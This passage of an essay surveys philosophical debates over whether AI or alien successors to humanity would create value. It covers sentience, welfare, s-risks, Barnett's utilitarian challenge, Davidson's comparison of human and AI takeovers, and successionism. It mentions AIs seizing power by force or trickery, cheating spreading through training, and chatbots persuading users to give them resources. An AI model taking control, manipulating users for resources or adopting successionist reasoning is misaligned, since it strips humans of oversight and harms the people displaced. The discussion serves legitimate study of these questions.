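A high rate of recovery makes extinction matter less only if those who recover the resources do something good with them. In the fifth row, a high rate makes extinction worse, and in the last row, extinction leads to a better future. All of these figures leave out the harm to the people who die. MacAskill's remark is about a case near the favourable end, where there is a 90 percent chance of a later species and a 90 percent chance that aliens would settle the same space, and either would produce similar value. If the two chances are independent, only 1 percent of the long-term value is lost.

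Brauner and Grosse-Holz use a similar calculation to argue that pessimists should worry about extinction more than they do. They assume that a non-human civilisation would contain less good and less bad than a human one, and a worse ratio of good to bad. For example, it might have half the total and half the ratio, with a 50 percent chance of appearing if humans die out.

| Human future | Its net value | Non-human future | Its net value | Loss from extinction |
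|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 good, 40 bad | +20 | 21 good, 29 bad | −7 | 24 instead of 20 |
| 40 good, 60 bad | −20 | 12.5 good, 37.5 bad | −25 | −7.5 instead of −20 |

The pessimist in the second row still thinks the future would be better without humans, but by much less than before, because something worse might replace them. Optimists' estimates could rise or fall. If the non-human ratio were 90 percent as good as the human one, the loss in the first row would be about 16 instead of 24.

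Riché applies the same reasoning to AI. If aliens would use the reachable universe better than a misaligned AI from Earth would, it would be better if that AI stayed on Earth. Developers could therefore give early AI systems an active preference against settling space, and remove it once they were sure the systems would accept correction.

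## What a successor's future would be worth

The comparisons in the last section used invented figures for how much value other civilisations would create. A realistic figure for any successor depends on whether its members would be sentient, whether their lives would go well, and whether a good future needs more than good lives, such as the survival of humanity, particular relationships, or fair treatment of the people whom a successor displaces. The first two questions are at least partly factual, but the third is moral, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it.

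### Whether successors would be sentient

The number of minds at stake could be enormous. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 conversation, Carlsmith estimates that a human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The largest public training run at the time, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as one brain performs in 16,000 years. Half a million such runs a year would perform as many operations as the brains of everyone alive, though operations are only a loose measure of experience.

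Carlsmith thinks machines could in principle be conscious. He imagines someone who discovers that her brain is a computer made of gold. Engineers build a silver computer that runs the same program. It would behave exactly as she does, including reporting that it is conscious. The program doesn't depend on what the computer is made of, so whatever process leads her to think she is conscious also runs in the silver copy. If the gold computer is conscious, it would be odd for the silver one not to be.

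Human brains might not be computers in this sense, though. Philosophers often imagine replacing neurons one at a time with electronic parts, without the person ever noticing a change. Carlsmith points out that physics might not allow this. Cells run on a molecule called ATP, and the brain may depend on so many of ATP's properties that no substitute would work unless engineers redesigned everything else. He concludes only that this popular argument for machine consciousness is weaker than its supporters believe, not that consciousness needs biology. He also takes seriously the objection that a simulated brain might only simulate consciousness, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet.

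Even if machines can be conscious, AI successors might not be, though the AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects they would be. Octopuses and people are so distantly related that they probably evolved consciousness separately, which suggests to him that consciousness arises naturally in complex minds. He adds that most scientific theories explain consciousness as a kind of information processing. On global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of whatever information it broadcasts to many of its specialised parts at once, and an AI could do that too.

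Soares suspects instead, in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), that human consciousness is a fairly accidental result of our evolutionary history. He describes an imaginary time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe until the actions happen to fill it with paperclips. The machine would achieve as much as a brilliant planner without thinking, so steering the future doesn't by itself require experience. Soares also warns against inferring inner lives from behaviour. If people always thought "I sneezed" after sneezing, a dog's sneeze would be poor evidence that the dog thought so too. The same doubt applies to Barnett's octopuses, whose consciousness people infer largely from their behaviour.

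Soares is about 90 percent confident that, of several hundred unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious. He puts the chance that many advanced species of evolved aliens are sentient at between a quarter and a third, and the chance that his whole picture contains a huge mistake at one in four. He has published only part of his reasoning for these numbers.

Consciousness might also exist in only a few parts of a successor's world. *Losing the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that the most efficient form of some deep kind of reflection might be conscious, but that an AI would probably not need such reflection for most of the matter and energy it used. An AI that began conscious might also remove consciousness from later versions of itself if being conscious served none of its goals.

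### Whether their lives would go well

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), considers an economy of copied human minds whose owners want only the highest return. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but Bostrom thinks we can infer little from this about how the copies would feel. Owners could adjust a worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so they would choose whichever mood made the worker most productive.

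Nobody knows which mood makes workers most productive. Surveys find that people rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which might mean that moderate happiness helps people function. But cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that a person was healthy and well regarded, so people may be happier than their work requires. Joyful people may also be more prone to fanciful ideas, and an owner might prefer workers with an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom imagines a worker that strains on a steep treadmill and will get its next break in 49 years, when it dies. He finds it equally possible that joyful eagerness is best for most jobs, in which case the same economy could be close to paradise.

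A very small difference in productivity could determine whether workers are anxious or contented. If anxious workers produced 1 percent more, owners who cared only about returns would make every worker anxious. A rule requiring contentment would reduce output by only about 1 percent, so a successor that cared even slightly about its workers could accept it, provided it didn't have to match the output of rivals who ignored the rule.

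AIs that don't descend from human minds might have no use for either mood. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain could disappear if a better motivation system calculated how well each outcome served the AI's goals. One of Barnett's readers thought clever minds would have little need for pain because they can foresee what will damage them, but might still find fear and stress useful. The same reader expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. If so, the quality of their working lives would matter more than what they did with the proceeds.

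### Suffering on a vast scale

In 2017 Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor wrote about risks of astronomical suffering, often called s-risks. These are outcomes with severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth. Brian Tomasik had earlier described several ways they could arise. Settlers might spread wild animals, most of which live short and painful lives, to other planets. Scientists might run simulations so detailed that the creatures in them could suffer. Some smaller processes inside a large AI might feel distress, even if the AI as a whole did not.

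None of these requires a cruel successor. A successor might be kind to everyone it recognised as a person and never learn that the inhabitants of its simulations could feel anything. At the 20 watts or so that a human brain uses, the Sun's output could run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds. If a successor used one trillionth of that energy to simulate minds that suffer, there would be about 20 trillion of those minds, or 2,500 for every person now alive.

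Deliberate cruelty would probably be rarer but could be worse. Soares expects the very worst outcomes, like the very best, to come from conscious beings that share some human concerns, because a mind with no interest in happiness or misery has no reason to produce either on purpose. He thinks there is almost no chance of an outcome about as bad as physics allows, whoever is in charge. Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence could cause suffering but could also prevent suffering that nobody else had the power to stop. Buhler argues that concern for suffering is a handicap in the competition to settle space. If so, it is doubtful that a superintelligence would want to prevent suffering.

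### Barnett's challenge

In 2024 Barnett argued that total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible, shouldn't assume that a future run by unaligned AIs would be worse than a human one. Unaligned here means not sharing human preferences. Such AIs might still enjoy getting what they want, and Barnett sees no great moral difference between a person's satisfaction at owning a luxury watch and an AI's satisfaction at making a paperclip.

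He also thinks people do a poor job of advancing utilitarian goals. They create most new conscious beings for other purposes, such as meat, and many want to preserve nature even though wild animals suffer there. If people had obedient AIs, he expects they would mainly buy comfort for themselves and their families. AIs trained on human writing would know the same moral ideas and might take utilitarian ones more seriously. They could also far outnumber people.

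Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* gave a less flattering picture of unaligned AI. People who would be happy for AIs to inherit the universe tend to think of them as children, but Christiano found it just as realistic to think of them as companies. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through space maximising its own equivalent of profit. Barnett answers that such machines could be conscious and enjoy their success. But Christiano also distinguished a mind whose interests matter from one that wants good things to happen, so people may owe an AI kindness without having any reason to give it control of the universe's resources.

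Ryan Greenblatt replied to Barnett that ordinary consumption, by people or by AIs, would matter little compared with minds created specifically to have good lives. For example, a civilisation might spend 99.9 percent of its resources on ordinary consumption, which yields 1 unit of welfare per unit of resources, and 0.1 percent on minds designed for the best possible lives, which yield 10,000. The 0.1 percent would then produce about ten times as much welfare as the rest. On these figures, the comparison between human and AI civilisations depends on which would contain more altruists, and Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to come closer to his own values than AIs would. Barnett objected that an AI could redesign itself for intense happiness for purely selfish reasons, and its happiness would count just as much. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have little reason to create many other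 minds, so few would benefit.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the case for human control with a toy model. It assumes a million possible values, of which humanity holds 1,000, including Shah's, with equal weight. An AI aligned with humanity gives Shah's value a weight of one in 1,000. An unaligned AI holds S values picked at random. It has an S in a million chance of holding Shah's value and gives it a weight of 1/S if it does, so the expected weight is one in a million whatever S is, a thousandth of the weight under human control.

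Nearly all of that advantage comes from assuming that the AI's values are picked at random. If an AI with 1,000 values had an even chance of having learned Shah's from human text, the expected weight would be one in 2,000, and human control would be only twice as good. Barnett objected that nobody knows what future human generations will value either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and might not last another 500. Shah accepted that human values could drift for the worse but expected to have more in common with future people than with unaligned AIs.

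Another reader argued for keeping people in charge because they could always hand over to AIs later, whereas a handover might be impossible to undo. Barnett replied that the option to hand over later is valuable only if humanity would use it well. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, likewise warns that even if people survive, the future could fall far short of what is possible. If a human-run future would achieve a tenth of its potential and an AI-run future nothing, doubling the value of the human-run future would do as much good as preventing an otherwise certain AI takeover.

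### A human ruler or an AI one

Barnett compares AIs with humanity as a whole, but one person or a small group might use AI to seize control. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking such a takeover would be worse than one by AI itself, though he presents the piece as a rough note.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers reward AIs for being honest and kind, and can watch their behaviour, and to some extent their reasoning, far more closely than any society watches its members. Current models seem to Davidson nicer than most people. But neither the average AI nor the average person would seize power, so a takeover is evidence about the character of whoever carried it out.

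This evidence may count more against AIs, because their values are harder to predict. In an invented example, everyone gets a score for how well they would use the universe. The scores follow normal distributions, and in the simplest version anyone who scores below 30 would seize power if they could.

| | People | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 30 |
| Share who would seize power | 2% | 16% |
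| Average score of those who would, if only values matter | 26 | 14 |
| The same, if values and restraint have a correlation of 0.5 | 38 | 37 |

AIs are better on average, but the AIs that would seize power are much worse than the people who would. Davidson thinks this version exaggerates the problem. Whether an agent takes over depends less on its long-term aims than on its willingness to cooperate, obey the law and accept correction. Developers might fail to instil that willingness in an AI but still give it decent aims. In the last row, where values and restraint are only loosely linked, AI and human rulers come out about equal. If the link is loose only for AIs, the AI is clearly better, at 37 against 26 for the person.

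Davidson gives reasons to think the link is stronger in people. Those who try to take over a country tend to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and some are sadistic or vengeful, which he considers much less likely in an AI. A human ruler might also mishandle threats from other powers, but could avoid this by taking an AI's advice. However, many ruthless people do harm to get power, and a ruler who already had total control and enormous wealth would have less reason to do so.

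His case for AI depends on AIs staying as nice as they now seem, and he isn't sure they will. Developers increasingly train models on automated tasks, and this might give them an urge to make progress every minute or a dislike of anything not strictly necessary. An AI driven mainly by such urges might fill the universe with activity of little worth. Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating support that worry. Davidson suggests training coding agents in simulated companies, where they would have colleagues and customers to treat well. He also expects AIs that work in counselling or teaching to get more training in kindness than those in logistics or engineering, so the industry a successor came from could affect what it did with the universe.

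### Soares's ranking

Soares ranks four possible heirs to the reachable universe by how valuable he expects their futures to be. Humanity with a superintelligence that pursues what people would ideally want comes first by far, followed by humanity with no superintelligence, a randomly chosen alien species, and a misaligned AI built with anything like current methods. He expects a large fall in value at each step, though he is less sure that humans without superintelligence would do better than aliens.

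He sorts outcomes into seven classes. For a humanity that somehow never builds superintelligence, his odds convert to these rounded percentages:

| Class | What it means | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations | 15% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% |
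| Conscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no experience | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Near 0 |

These figures are mostly not a judgement on human rule, because Soares gives unaided humans only a 20 percent chance of keeping their part of the universe. He gives a 50 percent chance that evolved aliens take it, and a 30 percent chance that it goes to an AI that aliens built and lost control of. He treats a utopia as practically certain under a superintelligence that did what people would ideally want, which one reader thought was true by definition. He expects a misaligned AI to produce a "valueless wasteland". He calls all his numbers rough and unstable.

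Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because evolution produces minds that have to survive and often live among others, as human ancestors did. Training an AI to be good at tasks involves different pressures, so he thinks it is less likely to produce anything people would recognise as kindness. The experiments on language models described earlier are some evidence against this, since these models pick up human preferences from text, but nobody knows how much of that would remain in a superintelligence.

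The underlying disagreement is about where value comes from. Soares and Greenblatt think a future will contain a great deal of value only if something powerful wants it to. Barnett thinks value could also arise as a by-product, when conscious minds pursue other things and enjoy getting them. If Bostrom is right that a mind's mood would be easy to adjust, this by-product could easily be lost, because whoever designs the minds can remove any feeling that isn't useful.

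Some philosophers hope that superintelligent minds would discover moral truths and act on them. Carlsmith doubts that the motivation to act on them would survive strong competition, even if such truths exist. Correct mathematics usually makes an agent more powerful, but if an error in one branch gave an advantage, selection would favour minds that made the error. Similarly, if caring about the good slowed agents down, selection would favour those who knew what was good and ignored it. Some of the motivation could survive if the competition ended soon enough.

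### How one assumption can reverse the ranking

People who agree on the probabilities can still rank the same futures in opposite orders. The figures below are invented, but they reflect Soares's view that an AI's universe would probably be empty and Davidson's view that people are more likely than AIs to be cruel.

| Outcome | Value | Human-run | AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +100 | 40% | 20% |
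| Mediocre | +10 | 55% | 0% |
| Nobody conscious | 0 | 0% | 79% |
| Vast suffering | −X | 5% | 1% |

If X is how bad the worst outcome is, the expected value of the human-run future is 0.4 × 100 + 0.55 × 10 − 0.05X, or 45.5 − 0.05X. For the AI-run future it is 20 − 0.01X. If the worst outcome is as bad as the best one is good (X = 100), the human-run future is worth 40.5 and the AI-run future 19. If it is ten times as bad (X = 1,000), the human-run future is worth −4.5 and the AI-run future 10. The AI-run future is worth more when X is above about 640.

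The right value of X depends on how much happiness it would take to make up for extreme suffering, which no experiment could reveal. Some people think no amount would be enough. For them, X is effectively infinite, and the best future is the one with the lowest chance of vast suffering, even if it contains nobody.

### Whether good lives are enough

All these comparisons count only how well things go for whoever exists. Many people think that human extinction would be a further loss, even if happier beings took our place. Barnett calls this view "human species preservationism" and rejects it as a prejudice in favour of one species. He thinks extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he doesn't think that would be far worse than the deaths from old age that billions of people already face over the coming decades.

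The comparison leaves out that people who die of old age usually leave behind children and friends who remember them, and that others can carry on their unfinished work. If all humans died, only the successors could do these things, and they might not care to.

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She doesn't claim that human bodies have any special moral worth. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she objects to replacing humanity for the same reason. She could accept very gradual change if each generation approved of the next. Barnett's complaint is roughly that people have used similar words to defend racism. But preferring one's own children doesn't mean thinking that other children matter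 less, and someone could refuse to be replaced by AIs while objecting to cruelty towards them.

Soares reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He would welcome friendship with very strange minds and thinks machines can be people. But he regards this openness as a human value that other minds may lack, and he doesn't think it obliges anyone to be indifferent about who inherits the universe. A tolerant person would, for example, try to protect an alien species that a stronger one was about to wipe out.

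Whether a successor treats the people it displaces fairly is a separate question from how good its future would be. A successor that seized the Earth by force and then created trillions of happy minds would have wronged the people it displaced, much as a thief who spends stolen money on a hospital has still robbed someone. A strict utilitarian would simply weigh the harm to the victims against the happiness of the trillions. Most other moral views treat the victims' rights as a limit on what anyone may do to them, however large the benefit to others.

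### Those who would welcome replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that people should bring about their own extinction if they could create artificial beings with better lives. He starts from the claim that people have a strong reason to make the world much better for future generations when they can do so with little sacrifice. Engineers who could choose any physical and psychological traits could make beings with better lives than any human's, and the Earth's resources would do more good supporting those beings. The argument applies only to successors designed to live well, so it does not support replacing humanity with whatever beings commercial competition produces.

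The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. At a symposium in New York, he described humanity as carrying a torch and asked whether it was the best carrier. He suggested that an AI might carry the torch much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine. The guests applauded loudly but didn't all agree. Some called themselves AI successionists, and others were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to change their own species.

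Others who are comfortable with the prospect think of AIs as humanity's children. Moravec called future machines our progeny, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, compares AIs to children whom parents guide and then let go. But they assume much of the likeness they need to show. Parents can expect their children to feel joy and affection because those children have human brains, but Barnett and Soares disagree about whether an AI could feel either.

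Some people hold a version of the Panglossian view that Bostrom rejected, and would let evolution and competition choose humanity's replacement. Carlsmith answers with a story in which a small fish creates a middle-sized one, which creates a big one, and each new fish eats its maker. The middle fish can be glad that the process produced it and still have good reason to end the process there. Carlsmith still hopes for deep change in humanity's morals and biology. He worries that shutting down all competition would lead to stagnation, and he looks for a middle course between controlling the future and giving up control of it.

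### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, examines why people come to see AI as humanity's rightful heir, at first setting aside whether they are right. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they want to think of themselves as good people. They may also fear becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, and have grown up believing that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all these tensions because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and humanity's replacement as progress. Kulveit therefore expects versions of it to spread, most strongly among people close to AI development. AIs may help spread it, since those that convince users they are conscious can gain attention and protection.

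One reader objected that the same method could discredit almost any belief. Fear of AI catastrophe, for example, might spread because people enjoy feeling that they know an important secret. Kulveit answered that many ideas spread because they help people predict or coordinate things, whereas successionism does neither, and that hardly any philosophers endorse it. These points make its popularity worth explaining, but they don't prove the idea false. Another reader suggested that most people who hold it were never troubled by the risks and so had no tension to relieve.

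Kulveit thinks the idea is false and dangerous. His main complaint is that its defenders switch between the modest claim that some handover might one day be desirable and the much bolder claim that the handover likely to happen if nobody intervenes would be good. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects successors could take over only by force or trickery. He also points out that chatbots already persuade some users to give them resources and campaign for their rights, though they haven't made much progress in moral philosophy. If a successor argued skillfully that it deserved the universe, that would therefore be weak evidence that it did.

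He would leave the decision to a later humanity that had become much wiser, individually and collectively. A reader who hopes for a union of humans and AIs liked the idea but thought it unrealistic, because AI is improving far faster than people.
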